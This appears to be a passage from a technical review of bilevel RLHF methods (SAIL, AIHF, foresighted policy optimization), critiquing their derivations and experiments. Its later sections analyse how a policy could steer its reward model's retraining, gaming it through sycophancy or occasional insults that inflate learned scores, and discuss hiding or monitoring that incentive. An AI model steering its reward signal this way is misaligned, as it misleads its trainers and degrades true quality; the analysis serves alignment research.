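The sampled version of this term is noisy. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so every margin m is zero and log σ(m) is −0.69. Each sampled pair therefore pushes down the probability of both its responses with a weight of 0.69, while its DPO weight is only 0.05 at β = 0.1, a common setting. These pushes cancel on average, so the true value of the term is zero. Subtracting the average of log σ(m) would reduce the noise without changing the expected gradient. The SAIL derivation omits this step, and the researchers instead multiply the term by a small coefficient.

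The demonstration code in the paper's appendix also departs from the formula, because it divides the extra term by the response's log-probability. Log-probabilities are negative, so this reverses the term's sign. A log-probability of −150 also makes the term 150 times smaller. If the experiments used this code, their extra term favored badly predicted pairs instead of discouraging them, and the results don't test the gradient Ding and colleagues derived.

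### A policy that labels its own pairs

Fresh samples need fresh labels, which are expensive. The "self-improving" in SAIL's full title refers to a variant in which the policy supplies some of the labels itself. Its implicit reward gives a probability σ(m) that one response beats another, and the algorithm draws the label with that probability. The objective mixes these labels with the original human ones, giving the policy's labels a weight of λ. Since the labels now depend on θ too, the gradient gains a third term:

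λ E[ log σ(m) · ∇ log σ(m) ], averaged over the policy's own labels.

These labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Without the third term, they would have no effect on average, because the policy already predicts its own labels perfectly well. The third term makes the policy more confident. For a pair in which one response leads by m, the derivative of the objective with respect to m is proportional to

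m · σ(m) · σ(−m).

This has the same sign as m, so training widens whatever lead already exists, whether or not people would agree with it.

### What the reduction assumes

SAIL's single-level problem is equivalent to the nested one only if the policy is the exact optimum for its reward. SAIL meets this condition by definition because it calculates the reward from the policy. In the usual pipeline, the policy falls short of the optimum for a separate reward model, so its log-ratio differs from the reward it was trained on. SAIL's gradient therefore doesn't describe how that policy would respond to a change in the reward model.

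The reduction also requires a KL penalty of exactly this form and a reference policy that gives every relevant response nonzero probability. It doesn't extend to PARL's other uses, such as factory design, where the best place for a workbench can't be worked out from a robot's policy.

Because SAIL has no separate reward model, its policy can't drift away from one. But the implicit reward can still be wrong about rare responses, and DPO-style methods are also prone to overoptimization. Only experiments can show whether SAIL reduces overoptimization.

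### SAIL against ordinary DPO

Ding and colleagues tested three variants, named after the sources of their prompts, responses and preferences (D for dataset, P for policy, R for reward model).

| Variant | Responses | Labels | Terms added to DPO | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDP | dataset | policy | self-labeling | 12% |
| DPP | policy | policy | sampling and self-labeling | 86% |
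| DPR | policy | separate reward model | sampling | 189% |

To limit the resources needed, the researchers focused mainly on runs where new responses made up at most 30% of the training data and the rest came from the fixed dataset. The experiments therefore optimize a blend of DPO and the bilevel objective.

The first experiments used Qwen1.5-0.5B, trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the trained model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses. The win rate was higher than DPO's by 11.6 points for DPP, 11.4 for DPR and 3.9 for DDP. These are the best results from a search over the share of new data and the coefficient on the added terms. DPP became unstable and did worse when the share exceeded 0.3 or the coefficient exceeded 0.4.

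DDP increased the implicit reward margin on held-out pairs by 0.45, compared with 0.03 for the other two variants, but its win rate improved least. Ding and colleagues suggest that it overfits to the kind of responses in the dataset. The self-labeling formula predicts the same result, since self-labeling increases confidence without adding information.

They then trained two larger models, Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3 (8 billion), on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses to general instructions. Here a response wins only if GPT-4 scores it higher out of 10 than the dataset's preferred response, so ties don't count as wins. The reward column shows the average score from Eurus-RM-7B, a separate reward model that also labeled DPR's pairs. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions, and GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers out of 10.

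| Model | Training | Win rate | Reward | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | instruction tuning only | 31.3% | 1,508 | 8.26 |
| Phi-3 | DPO | 34.2% | 1,637 | 8.44 |
| Phi-3 | DDP | 40.9% | 1,473 | 8.15 |
| Phi-3 | DPP | 46.7% | 2,090 | 8.55 |
| Phi-3 | DPR | 42.3% | 2,495 | 8.37 |
| Llama-3 | instruction tuning only | 34.0% | 1,434 | 8.10 |
| Llama-3 | DPO | 39.1% | 1,685 | 8.05 |
| Llama-3 | DDP | 36.4% | 1,675 | 8.08 |
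| Llama-3 | DPP | 50.4% | 2,051 | 8.33 |
| Llama-3 | DPR | 47.2% | 2,587 | 8.61 |

The best variant raised Llama-3's win rate from 39.1% to 50.4%. Changes on MT-Bench were smaller and less consistent. DPR came first on Llama-3 but scored below DPO on Phi-3. DDP's win rate on Llama-3 was lower than DPO's.

DPR trained on labels from Eurus-RM-7B and scored highest under that reward model on both language models, but DPP had higher win rates. This is slight evidence that DPR mildly overoptimized the labeling model. The table has only one result per method, so it can't show whether quality would fall with further training.

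A bigger problem is the baseline, which is DPO on the fixed dataset. DPP and DPR differ from it both by training on fresh responses and by using the extra gradient term. Fresh responses alone might explain the gain, and none of the tables compares SAIL with the same procedure without the extra term. DPR also benefited from a reward model with 7 billion parameters. The abstract mentions improvements over iterative RLHF methods, but Ding and colleagues did not use iterative DPO or PPO as main baselines because both need so much computation.

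Vibhu Agrawal, a coauthor of Ding's, came closer in a master's paper with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In each round, the model trained on pairs generated from its own outputs in the previous round, as apparently did the DPO baseline. Automatic scorers labeled the pairs for three tasks: writing positive film reviews, avoiding toxic text and answering questions. Agrawal reports that SAIL did better than DPO, with the extra term's coefficient set to about 0.3 for film reviews and 0.1 for question answering. The evidence is a few learning curves, but it is the most relevant support for the term itself. To get contrasting pairs more simply, Agrawal also tried generating ten responses per prompt and training on the best and the worst.

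### Later tests of SAIL

Wu, Liu and colleagues, none of whom co-wrote the SAIL paper, tested SAIL on similar models and the same two datasets in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026). They found much smaller gains in win rate. The last column shows results with a penalty that they propose.

| Model and dataset | DPO: wins / ties | SAIL: wins / ties | SAIL with added penalty: wins / ties |
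|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 26% / 14% | 29% / 0% | 43% / 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B, UltraFeedback | 0% / 7% | 1% / 8% | 3% / 18% |
| Phi-3, UltraFeedback | 11% / 15% | 15% / 60% | 30% / 40% |
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 22% / 24% | 23% / 29% | 34% / 29% |

SAIL's advantage over DPO on Llama-3 shrank from 11 points to 1. Every result is a whole percentage, which suggests 100 test prompts. With that many, a 22% win rate has a standard error of about 4 points. Phi-3 is an exception if ties count, because SAIL lost only 25% of its comparisons while DPO lost 74%. The experiment isn't an exact replication, since even plain DPO had a much lower win rate on Llama-3 than in the original paper.

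It is also unclear whether this version of SAIL included the bilevel term. Read literally, the printed algorithm samples pairs, computes the loss on them and differentiates that loss, treating the samples as fixed and leaving out the bilevel term. If the term was left out, the SAIL column shows what online DPO achieves, and the small differences measure the value of fresh samples.

Wu and colleagues mainly study the shape of SAIL's objective, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, apart from a normalizing constant. For these policies, DPO's objective on fixed data is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. SAIL's objective may not be concave, because its samples change with the policy. They guarantee concavity only while β times the distance from the starting parameters is below 0.174, which means a distance below 1.74 when β = 0.1.

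To fix this, they subtract γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) from the objective, which swaps the two policies in the usual KL penalty. This penalty is large when the policy stops producing responses that are likely under the reference policy. With a large enough γ, the objective is dome-shaped, with a single peak, throughout a bounded region around the starting point, and the number of samples needed to come within ε of that peak grows only slightly faster than 1/ε. The penalty raised win rates in all four rows of the table. However, the tests did not include DPO with the same penalty, so the gain may come from better regularization that would help DPO just as much.

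On four simulated robot tasks, SAIL with the penalty beat PEBBLE, the iterated RLHF baseline from PARL's experiments, by 0.35 to 0.58 standard deviations. On Walker Walk, it beat PEBBLE by 0.48 standard deviations and plain SAIL by 0.87, so plain SAIL may have done worse than iterated RLHF there.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* includes SAIL, with the extra sampling term, as a baseline on two Qwen3 models. A frozen reward model labeled the policy's response pairs. After training, this reward model scored the 8-billion-parameter model's response above the starting model's on 67% of prompts. But when GPT-4 compared the model's outputs with the dataset's preferred responses, the win rate was 25.0%, almost unchanged from 24.6% before training. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 5.9% to 7.8%. The extra term therefore didn't prevent a gap between the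 training reward and GPT-4's judgments, but the comparison lacks an online DPO run, so we can't tell whether the gap would have been larger without the term.

Other 2026 work, such as *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, keeps SAIL's objective and protects it against worst-case labels. The SAIL experiments described here use models of up to 8 billion parameters, and only Agrawal's work with GPT-2 reports a direct comparison with online DPO on equal terms.

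### Adding demonstrations to the reward model's training

Before RLHF, a language model usually learns to imitate demonstrations, which are good responses written by people or by another model. The sequential pipeline uses these only to create the starting policy. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, also use them to train the reward model. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), solves

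choose ν to maximize w E_demo[ log π_ν(y|x) ] + E_pairs[ log σ( r_ν(x, y_w) − r_ν(x, y_l) ) ],

where π_ν maximizes E[ r_ν(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first average is used to find a reward whose trained policy would be likely to write the demonstrations. The second is the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective on a fixed set of comparisons. If w is zero, the two levels separate and the method becomes the sequential pipeline. The objective depends on the policy only through the demonstrations, and the reward model can't improve its score by changing which pairs people compare.

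The earlier formula for how a KL-penalized policy responds to its reward gives the gradient of the demonstration term:

∇_ν E_demo[ log π_ν(y|x) ] = (1/β) · ( E_demo[ ∇r_ν(x, y) ] − E_π_ν[ ∇r_ν(x, y) ] ).

This term raises the scores of demonstrations and lowers those of the policy's own responses, without a Hessian or new labels. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, the policy writes the bad response C 49% of the time. If the demonstrations never contain C, the derivative for its score is −0.98 at w = 1, compared with −0.014 from the original comparisons. Demonstrations can therefore correct an error that the preference data barely covers. But the term also lowers the score of a good response if the policy writes it more often than the demonstrators did.

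The algorithm alternates between the policy and the reward model:

1. Improve the policy on the current reward with a reinforcement learning method such as PPO.
2. Sample a demonstration, a response from the new policy and a labeled pair.
3. Move the reward parameters one step along the combined gradient, then repeat.

The policy doesn't have to reach its optimum in each round. Li and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the policy's average distance from its optimum and the average squared hypergradient are both at most of order 1/√K after K rounds.

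The AIHF paper also gives a statistical reason to pool demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose two responses are equally good, 100 demonstrations are split evenly between them, and 10 comparisons happen to favor the first by 6 to 4. The sequential pipeline starts from an even split and then applies a reward learned from only the ten comparisons, so it generates the first response 60% of the time. AIHF pools all 110 observations and generates it 51% of the time. But this argument assumes that a policy should match how often people write or choose a response. If both sources favored the first response 60 to 40 with unlimited data, AIHF would generate it 60% of the time and the sequential pipeline 69%, so the sequential pipeline would have the better policy if the first response really is better.

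### AIHF against the sequential pipeline

The smaller experiments used Pythia models and a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results. The larger experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and measured its average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Direct AIHF avoids the nested problem by adding the demonstrations to DPO's loss.

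| Method | Pythia 1B, 5,000 comparisons | Pythia 1B, 10,000 comparisons | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | 0.71 | 0.90 | – |
| DPO | 0.46 | 0.47 | 63.2% |
| Direct AIHF | 0.75 | 0.80 | 64.3% |
| AIHF | 1.17 | 1.19 | 64.8% |

On Pythia, AIHF's lead over the sequential pipeline was larger with fewer comparisons, as one would expect if demonstrations make up for missing preference data. The nested version also did much better than Direct AIHF. At 7 billion parameters, AIHF gained 1.6 points over DPO and Direct AIHF gained 1.1, so most of the improvement didn't need a nested problem. Li and colleagues couldn't run PPO at this size on their hardware, so they used online DPO instead, with the learned reward model used to pick the best and worst of several responses.

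The reward model itself improved slightly. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank pairs of responses, AIHF averaged 72.6%, compared with 71.2% for ordinary preference training. The gain came almost entirely from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%.

A film-review task tested distribution mismatch more directly. The goal was to generate positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the gold reward. Li and colleagues trained a reward model and a policy with each method on 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 demonstrations, then had each reward model score its own policy's reviews. The distribution of these scores was close to that of the gold scores for AIHF, but not for the sequential pipeline. In related runs with 3,000 demonstrations, AIHF also earned more gold reward than the baselines at almost every KL distance from the reference, which a flatter reward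 alone wouldn't explain.

These results are better evidence against overoptimization than SAIL's win rates, but the task favored AIHF. Its demonstrations were the best outputs of a model trained on the gold reward, while the preference comparisons used low- and medium-quality outputs. Similar distributions also don't prove that the learned and gold rewards agree on individual reviews. The sequential pipeline kept its reward model frozen, while AIHF kept updating its own on the policy's latest responses. Li and colleagues did not test AIHF against iterated RLHF, which also updates the reward model this way but needs new labels.

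## What changes if the policy anticipates how the reward model will be retrained?

SAIL and AIHF both choose a reward by accounting for how the policy will respond to it. In iterated RLHF, the policy also influences the next reward model, because it generates the responses that people compare. When the policy is the leader in the bilevel problem, its objective takes this influence into account. This could discourage the policy from exploiting an error that the next round of labels would expose, but it could also teach the policy to produce data that make the next reward model assign rewards that are too high.

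### STA-RLHF and its successor

STA-RLHF introduced this order of play. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its solution method as nested optimization. This means retraining the reward model between policy updates, so that each update uses a current reward. Gauthier and colleagues call the method heuristic because it doesn't calculate how the retrained reward model depends on the policy.

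The later paper *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of STA-RLHF's five authors, addresses the missing dependence in ordinary reinforcement learning. It studies actor-critic methods, where a policy (the actor) learns alongside a second network (the critic) that predicts future reward. The actor is the leader, and the critic, as follower, takes many training steps for each step of the actor. The actor's gradient accounts for how the critic will change.

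Like PARL's hypergradient, that gradient needs an inverse Hessian, which is unstable when the curvature in some directions is close to zero. If the curvature in one direction is 0.001, inversion turns an error of 0.01 into an error of 10. Prakash and colleagues blame this instability for the poor results of earlier attempts, which used an iterative solver called conjugate gradient. They instead use the Nyström method, which approximates the Hessian from a random sample of its columns. Their algorithm matched or beat PPO on a range of control tasks, but only with both the nesting and the Nyström method. These tasks had known rewards, so the results show that the computation can work but don't test it on human preferences.

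### The parameter-steering term

Gauthier and colleagues derive the full gradient for RLHF. The policy's objective F(θ) is, as before, its average score under the retrained reward model ν*(θ), minus the KL penalty. The policy's parameters θ affect that score in two ways: they change which responses the policy writes, and they change the reward model that scores them. The gradient therefore has two parts:

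∇F(θ) = (usual policy gradient, with ν* held fixed) + (change in ν* as θ changes) · ḡ,

where ḡ = E[ ∇_ν r(x, y) ] is the direction in which changing the reward parameters would most increase the policy's average score. The second part is the parameter-steering term. PPO and similar algorithms compute only the first part.

To make the second part easier to interpret, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics for measuring how much one data point affects a fitted model. Suppose a training sample receives a tiny extra weight ε. The best parameters then move by ε times

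I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_ν ℓ(x, y),

where ℓ is the loss on that sample and H is the Hessian of the whole training loss. As a minimal example, take a reward model that gives every response the same score ν, fitted by squared error to people's ratings. If the ratings average 2, then ν = 2. Adding a response rated 5 with weight ε moves the average to about 2 + 3ε, so that response has an influence of 3.

The policy moves the reward model by making some responses more common, which amounts to giving them extra weight in the training data. The steering term therefore has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient, and the two parts combine into one. The anticipating policy follows the ordinary gradient for an implicit effective reward,

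r̃(x, y) = r_ν*(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y).

The added term measures how far training on a response would raise the average score of everything the policy writes. In the minimal example, ḡ is 1, so the response rated 5 has an effective reward of 2 + 3 = 5. Although the reward model gives every response the same score, each response's effective reward equals its true rating.

### The case for self-correction

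Gauthier and colleagues argue that an anticipating policy is naturally self-correcting, because it discounts responses that the reward model currently overrates and favors those it underrates. The minimal example supports this claim, and an original calculation extends the example. Suppose people give absolute ratings, and engineers fit the reward model by squared error and include a freely adjustable constant. At the best fit, the errors must average zero over the policy's responses, since otherwise shifting the constant would reduce the loss. The policy's average learned score therefore equals its average true rating, even if the rest of the reward model is crude. A policy that maximizes its average score after retraining thus also maximizes its average true rating, and the effective reward of each response is exactly its rating.

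This result strongly favors anticipation, but the correction comes from human labels. A response's influence depends on its loss, which depends on how people would rate it, so computing the effective reward of a new response requires its label. With absolute ratings, exact anticipation amounts to reinforcement learning directly on human ratings, which a reward model is meant to make unnecessary.

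The result also relies on absolute ratings. In a comparison, any constant added to both scores cancels out, so the average learned score need not match the average true reward. The version that Gauthier and colleagues derive for comparisons doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Alignment collapse

When training ignores the steering term, the result is what Gauthier and colleagues call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the exploitative outputs reinforces the errors. Their appendix gives a somewhat different account, in which retraining corrects the exploited error but the policy has by then moved to another region where the reward model is unreliable. The second account is easier to reconcile with accurate labels, which would normally lower an overrated response's score.

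The paper's clearest theoretical case, which involves neither mechanism, has a policy that outputs a single vector y and a reward model that scores it as w · y. With a quadratic cost on the size of y, the policy's best response always points in the same direction as w. The reward model then trains on that response alone, which can change the length of w but not its direction, so y and w never leave their initial line. If the best output is not on that line, they never reach it, and under the paper's assumptions they also settle beyond the best point on the line.

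The collapse in this case comes from missing data. No response off the line ever receives a rating, so the reward model can't learn that another direction is better. The proof covers only the policy that ignores the steering term, and the paper doesn't prove in general that an anticipating policy ends up better aligned. It would in this setting, at least without regularization, because a fully retrained reward model scores the single response correctly. But an anticipating policy would need ratings for responses off the line to find the right direction, and an ordinary reward model could also learn that direction from those ratings.

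### Three versions of the correction

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's reward with an adjustable weight γ. The exact version, ḡ · I(x, y), needs an inverse Hessian. A relaxed version avoids it with three approximations: it replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, uses the current reward model instead of the fully retrained one, and replaces the average gradient ḡ with the gradient for the response being scored. The result matches TracIn, an existing method that estimates influence from the effect of a single training step. For squared error on ratings it is

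relaxed correction = −( r(y) − U(y) ) · ‖∇_ν r(y)‖²,

where U is the true reward. An overrated response loses reward and an underrated one gains it. The squared length of the gradient measures how easily training can change the response's score.

In the earlier three-response example, the reward model correctly scores the good response A at 1 but gives the bad response C a score of 3, which is 4 above its true reward of −1. If γ times the squared gradient length is 0.75, C's corrected score is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0, while A's stays at 1. At β = 0.5, the best policy would then produce C 0.2% of the time instead of 49%. If that multiplier were 1, the corrected score would equal the true reward for every response, so the relaxed correction works by mixing the true reward into the learned one.

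For comparisons, the relaxed correction becomes

−δ · ∇r(y) · ( ∇r(y) − ∇r(y′) ),

where y′ is the reference response and δ is the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer y, minus the true probability. This usually penalizes an overrated response, but the product of gradients can be negative. Suppose the reward is w times some feature, which equals 1 for y and 2 for y′. If the model is too confident in y, retraining raises w to widen y′'s lead, and y's own score goes up with it. The formula then gives y a bonus, even though its standing relative to y′ has fallen. Multiplying δ by the squared length of the gradient difference would avoid the problem.

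The true reward is unavailable in practice, so a third version estimates the error from two successive checkpoints of the reward model. In the rating case,

lookahead correction = r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y).

If the latest update lowered a response's score from 3.0 to 2.8, the method treats the response as still overrated. With a weight of 5, it subtracts five times that drop, or 1.0, from the new score, which gives 1.8. For comparisons, the method estimates δ from the change in the score gap between the two responses.

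Lookahead needs no labels for the responses being scored, but it departs furthest from the original idea. It extrapolates the change between reward model checkpoints, which reflects the data the reward model was just trained on. The exact term instead predicts how the reward model would change if the policy wrote a given response more often.

| Version | What it measures | Needs an inverse Hessian | Needs true preferences for each candidate |
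|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | effect of training on the response on the policy's average score | yes | yes |
| Relaxed | effect of one training step on the response's own score | no | yes |
| Lookahead | recent change in the reward model's predictions | no | no |

### Simulations with a known true reward

The first test used a 50-dimensional output in which only three dimensions affected the true reward. Iterated RLHF with a linear reward model shifted the output along the other 47 and lost true reward, while relaxed FPO ended close to the ideal output. But the relaxed correction gave FPO's policy access to the true reward during optimization. At the ideal output the squared gradient length is 12, and γ was 0.1, so the policy's objective there was 1.2 times the true reward minus 0.2 times the learned one, apart from the penalty on output size. A policy trained on that objective would very likely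 find the peak of the true reward.

The second simulation had 10 dimensions, and its reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The true reward peaked at 10 and fell off smoothly with distance. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps and the reward model trained on the 50 latest outputs, five of them new. The reward model learned from the true reward rather than from comparisons. Iterated RLHF first improved and then drifted away from the peak. Relaxed FPO converged to it, and the difference held across five random seeds. The FPO policy's objective again contained the true reward.

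Gauthier and colleagues then varied the setup only for iterated RLHF. Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Enlarging the store of recent outputs from 1 to 500 didn't reliably help, but keeping every past output brought the policy close to the peak. So two ordinary changes, a larger reward model and a complete data history, achieved most of FPO's benefit without requiring the true reward during policy training.

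The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, but the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian was negative at all 81 checkpoints examined. Even so, the relaxed correction pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as a version with the inverse Hessian, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 means identical directions).

That agreement may not carry over to language models. The simulated policy's outputs were close together because the exploration noise was small and shrank during training. When a policy produces nearly the same response every time, that response's gradient is almost the same as the average gradient ḡ, so replacing one with the other changes little. A language model answers many kinds of prompts, and the gradient of a single response can differ a lot from the average.

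### The Llama experiment

The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy. The reward model was a DeBERTa network already trained to score responses, with everything frozen except its final layer. Each of 500 iterations went as follows:

1. The policy wrote eight responses of up to 32 tokens to one prompt from UltraFeedback.
2. The algorithm picked the response with the highest learned reward, plus a correction in the FPO runs.
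3. The reward model trained on a comparison between that response and one from the frozen starting model.
4. The policy trained to imitate the selected response.

Both models accumulated gradients over four iterations, so each made about 125 updates. The experiment took about 10 hours on a laptop, excluding the judging. Gauthier and colleagues then had each trained policy answer the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers with no labels showing which policy had produced them.

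| Comparison | First method wins | Second method wins | Ties | First method's share, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against iterated RLHF | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against iterated RLHF | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

All three policies scored about 49% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the gains on TruthfulQA didn't come with a visible loss elsewhere.

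Relaxed FPO clearly beat iterated RLHF, but it also had more information. Iterated RLHF used the simulated human preferences for one chosen response per iteration, or 500 in total. Relaxed FPO used them for all eight candidates in each iteration, or 4,000 in total, to decide which response to imitate. A fair comparison would let iterated RLHF use the same 4,000 judgments, either to train its reward model or to help pick the best response.

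The simulated preferences also came from an unusual source, a frozen copy of the starting model that scored each response by how predictable its text was, averaged over tokens. This score rewards typical text and doesn't measure truthfulness or helpfulness. Favoring responses to which the starting model gives high probability probably also keeps the policy close to that model, much as a KL penalty would. Gauthier and colleagues didn't compare the trained policies with the starting model on TruthfulQA, so Relaxed FPO might have won because it damaged the starting model's performance less.

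Some of the published answers suggest another explanation. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, the iterated RLHF policy correctly answered that none do, while the relaxed FPO policy declined to provide information. The relaxed FPO policy also declined to say how much of the brain people use, while the iterated RLHF policy gave a false figure of 2%. The judge's instructions were to penalize confident falsehoods, so declining would often win. The paper doesn't report how often each policy declined.

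Lookahead FPO is the version engineers could use in practice, but the evidence for it is weaker. It won on 242 questions and lost on 201, which gives p = 0.029 in a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement, and about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each policy also came from a single training run, so the test can't show whether another random seed would reverse the 41-question difference.

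None of the language-model results directly measures the gap between learned and true reward. The closest measure, in an appendix, is how often lookahead correctly identifies whether the reward model overrates or underrates a response. It was right about the sign of the error for 92.7% of candidates, and for 99.6% of those with above-median errors. This is good support for the estimator, but it doesn't show that the errors became smaller or that the learned reward stopped rising faster than the true one. The researchers had simulated true scores for thousands of candidates, so plotting both rewards over training would have been a natural test of overoptimization.

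### Can the policy gain by misleading the reward model?

A policy that anticipates retraining still maximizes a learned score. It avoids exploiting the current reward model's errors only when doing so raises its score under the retrained model. Gauthier and colleagues note that responses which push the reward model toward overrating them "receive a positive implicit bonus". They also describe sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model this way. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the exact term naturally guards against reward hacking.

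For squared error, the exact correction to a response's reward is

−( r(y) − U(y) ) · ḡ · H⁻¹ ∇r(y).

The first factor is the response's error, as in the relaxed version. The rest measures how correcting that error would affect the average score of everything the policy writes. If lowering an overrated response's score also lowers that average, the response gets a penalty. But if the correction raises the scores of the policy's other responses enough to raise the average, the overrated response gets a bonus.

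An example constructed for this report shows this with comparisons. Suppose a reward model can detect only politeness and scores each response as w times a feature that is +1 for a polite response, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for an insult. The true rewards for these three responses are 0.5, 0 and −4. Each comparison pairs the policy's response with a neutral one from the reference policy, and there is no KL penalty.

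A policy that is always polite wins 62% of its comparisons with a neutral response. Retraining sets the reward model's weight on politeness to w = 0.5, which matches the true reward of a polite response, and the average learned score is 0.5. If the policy instead insults the user 10% of the time, and people prefer the neutral response to an insult 98% of the time, retraining raises w to 0.66, so the reward model overrates polite responses. The average learned score rises to 0.66 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.53, but the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.05.

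The two corrections treat the insult in opposite ways, as their values for the always-polite policy show:

| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Exact correction | Effective reward | Relaxed correction (γ = 1) | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insult | −4 | −0.5 | +1.53 | 1.03 | −0.36 | −0.86 |

The reward model overrates the insult, scoring it −0.5 instead of −4. The exact term gives the insult a large bonus because correcting this error raises the scores of polite responses. The relaxed term depends only on the insult's own score, which the correction would lower, so it penalizes the insult. Replacing the average gradient with the response's own gradient therefore saves computation and also removes the incentive to accept lower scores on some responses to raise the scores of others.

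This makes the relaxed version safer than the exact one in the example, but it weakens the theoretical argument for FPO. The argument is that a fully anticipating policy would be well aligned and that the relaxed correction approximates it. In the example, the relaxed correction does better because it is a poor approximation.

The exact term gives the policy an incentive to steer the reward model mainly when that model is too limited to represent people's preferences or has too little data to learn them. With enough data, a reward model that can represent those preferences learns them whatever the policy writes. In the example, giving the model a separate score for insults would end the manipulation. Alignment collapse also appeared in the simulations when the reward model was too limited or had too little data, so the exact term is least reliable where the problem it addresses is most serious.

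A more capable reward model wouldn't help if people's judgments were mistaken. Suppose an answer with an invented citation has a true reward of −1 but would fool people into rating it 2. If the reward model currently gives it 0, even the relaxed correction raises its score, because the only available measure of the true reward is how people would rate it. With the same multiplier of 0.75, the score rises to 1.5 before the reward model has trained on any examples of the answer. Iterated RLHF would eventually learn the same mistake, but FPO would act on it sooner.

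### Keeping the incentive hidden

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if some behavior would improve a system's performance, and revealed if the training algorithm would lead the system to learn that behavior. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. In iterated RLHF, a policy could often raise its future scores by influencing the next reward model, so the incentive is present. It is hidden when each policy update uses a frozen reward model, and including the exact steering term is a deliberate choice to reveal it.

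One of their tests resembles the insult example, in which the policy sacrifices current reward to get a more generous reward model later. A learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to its current reward but takes 1 from the next. The learner is supposed to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Simple policy-gradient learners did, but adding population-based training, the outer loop described earlier, often produced cooperation, which sacrifices current reward for more reward later.

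Even without the outer loop and with all weight on the current reward, Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, failed the test in three of five runs. It cooperated 80–90% of the time in those runs. Because it usually repeated its previous choice, it tended to cooperate when earlier cooperation had already raised the reward, and it attributed the higher reward to its current choice.

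Iterated RLHF might favor policies that steer the reward model's retraining, even if the policy update has no term for that effect. If engineers run many versions of the pipeline and keep the one whose policy scores highest under its own retrained reward model, they favor runs whose policy happened to make its reward model give inflated scores. Scoring all the policies with a separate reward model, trained on none of their outputs, would avoid rewarding this steering.

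Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping, a way to hide the incentive again by rotating learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. In most settings, cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, though it could still reach 20% with 10 learners and selection at every step. The method didn't work well in their simulated news recommender. An RLHF version would train each policy against a reward model retrained on another policy's outputs. That would remove the reward for steering the retraining but bring back some distribution mismatch, because the reward model would no longer learn from the outputs it has to score.

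The steering term could also serve as a measurement. Gauthier and colleagues suggest monitoring it during iterated RLHF, since it generally remains nonzero after a policy trained without it has converged. Engineers could then look for responses with an unusually large influence on the next reward model and have people check them more closely. The policy would gain nothing from steering as long as neither its reward nor the choice between training runs depended on the measurement.

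## What if the reward model is chosen to be pessimistic about the policy's answers?

The exact steering term can reward a policy for making its next reward model too generous. Pessimistic methods do the opposite and pick the reward model against the policy. Many reward models fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, and they disagree most about responses that the comparisons rarely include. A pessimistic method takes the one least favorable to the policy and trains the policy to do well even under that one:

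choose π to maximize min over r in S of { E_π[ r(x, y) ] − E_base[ r(x, y′) ] } − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where S is the set of reward models consistent with the data. The second average is the score of a fixed baseline policy. Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so without a baseline the minimum could always go lower by subtracting the same amount from every score.

### A rare response that got lucky

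An original calculation shows the effect. Take two responses from the earlier example, A with a true reward of 1 and C with −1, and a reference policy that writes C 1% of the time. Suppose the dataset has only three comparisons between them, and C won two. The chance of that is about 4%, but a real dataset contains many rare responses, so some will be overrated by chance, and optimization will shift the policy toward those. Maximum likelihood puts C 0.69 points ahead of A. At β = 0.1 the trained policy then writes C 91% of the time, and its mean true reward is −0.82.

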